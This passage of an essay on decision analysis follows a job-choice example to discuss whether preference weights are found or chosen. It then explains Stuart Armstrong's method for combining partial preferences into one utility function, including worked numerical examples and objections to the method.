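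*Requisite decision modelling* describes a case study of a company that had to choose between an old product, which the government might ban, and an improved one, which might lose sales to competitors that used microchips. The board tried more and more pessimistic assumptions until the model favoured the old product. By then, no director believed all the assumptions. The directors could therefore see how much would have to go wrong before the decision changed, even if they didn't agree on exact numbers.

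Ruth could treat her weights the same way. The first version of her model ranks the bank highest, and she feels uneasy. The analyst asks whether something is missing from her list, whether she has misjudged the hours, or whether the weight on family time is too low. She rules out the first two. The analyst then shows her that the hospital ranks first if an hour is worth more than £1,790. She thinks about particular evenings with her children and decides that an hour is worth more than that. She settles on £1,900 and no longer feels uneasy about the result.

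It is hard to say whether she found this weight or chose it. Her unease suggests that she found it, since the result conflicted with something she already cared about. But Phillips writes that the goal of the process is to help "construct a new reality", which suggests that she chose it, though he is talking about the whole model and not just its weights.

An analyst could investigate by taking Ruth through the process twice, some months apart, starting once at £1,500 an hour and once at £3,000. If she ended near £1,900 both times, she probably had that weight before the process began. If she stopped at £1,800 the first time and £2,400 the second, the process had only narrowed the range, and she had picked a point within it. The second result seems more likely, because participants in the experiment by Sun and colleagues tended to stop too close to where they started.

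In that case, Ruth would have found that an hour is worth more than £1,790, but chosen the exact figure. Her decision between the bank and the hospital depends only on an hour being worth more than £1,790. But she may also have run out of new intuitions because she was tired, or because the analyst never asked an awkward question. A model can therefore be requisite even if its weights would fail Railton's test.

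### One utility function from scattered preferences

Stuart Armstrong, whose two theorems were described earlier, has tried to specify the process in enough detail for an AI to carry it out. He starts with *partial preferences*, the judgements people make when they think about particular situations, such as that one outcome is better than another or that some action was a mistake. The situations can be imaginary but must be reasonable, so what Ruth would want after brain surgery doesn't count. What she would want if she knew far more and thought much faster is also too far from ordinary life to count directly, but it counts indirectly if she now wishes her preferences were more like that. Armstrong therefore uses something like Railton's standard only when the person herself endorses it.

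His method adds most preferences together, weighted by how strongly the person holds them. For preferences about what kind of person to be, he uses a smoothed version of the lowest-score rule. Ruth's wishes about her own preferences can then adjust the weights, and very strong ones can change the method itself.

Armstrong says that in a sense no trade-off between two preferences is privileged in principle. The only general test is whether a result is Pareto-optimal, and many different weights can produce a result that passes. He therefore has to stipulate things such as which ways of combining preferences to start with and how strong a wish must be before it changes the method. He admits that these choices are somewhat arbitrary, but he is aiming for an adequate result rather than the best one. He is optimistic partly because the future may contain such vast resources that each preference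 could be satisfied to some extent with little loss to the others. Ruth can't rely on that, because she can take only one job.

Wei Dai objected that this approach assumes there is no objectively correct morality. If one moral theory were true and the method gave it control of only a small share of those resources, the outcome could be terrible. Armstrong replied that he would defer to such a theory if someone gave compelling reasons for it, but he thought this very unlikely.

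In *Toy model piece #5*, Armstrong explains why simply adding partial preferences can fail. Suppose Ruth prefers the bank to the hospital, and the hospital to both the council and the start-up, with all three preferences equally strong. For each preference, the method adds half a point to the preferred job's score and subtracts half a point from the other's.

| Method | Council | Start-up | Hospital | Bank |
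|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the preferences | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Matching the gaps | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Adding produces a tie between the hospital and the bank, because the hospital wins two comparisons and loses one. But Ruth preferred the bank the only time she compared them directly. Armstrong's solution is to set a target for how far the preferred option's utility should exceed the other's in each comparison, here one point, and to choose the utilities that come closest to meeting all the targets.

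The method can also handle preferences that are slightly inconsistent. Suppose Ruth adds that she prefers the bank to the council, again by one point. Her earlier preferences imply a gap of two points. If we minimise the sum of the squared errors, the hospital ends up two-thirds of a point above the council, and the bank two-thirds of a point above the hospital. The bank is then one and a third points above the council, a compromise between the one point she stated and the two points her earlier preferences imply.

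The method has no basis for comparing two groups of outcomes when no chain of comparisons connects them. In that case, Armstrong stipulates that every group has the same average utility. When a reader asked why, the answer was that nothing yet distinguishes one group from another. But this treats a lack of information as a judgement that the groups are equally good. Suppose Ruth prefers a mild headache to a bad one and an excellent holiday to a good one, each by one point, and has never compared headaches with holidays. Equal averages would make a mild headache as good as an excellent holiday, and better than a good one. If she said how bad a headache she would put up with for a good holiday, the analyst could use that trade-off instead.
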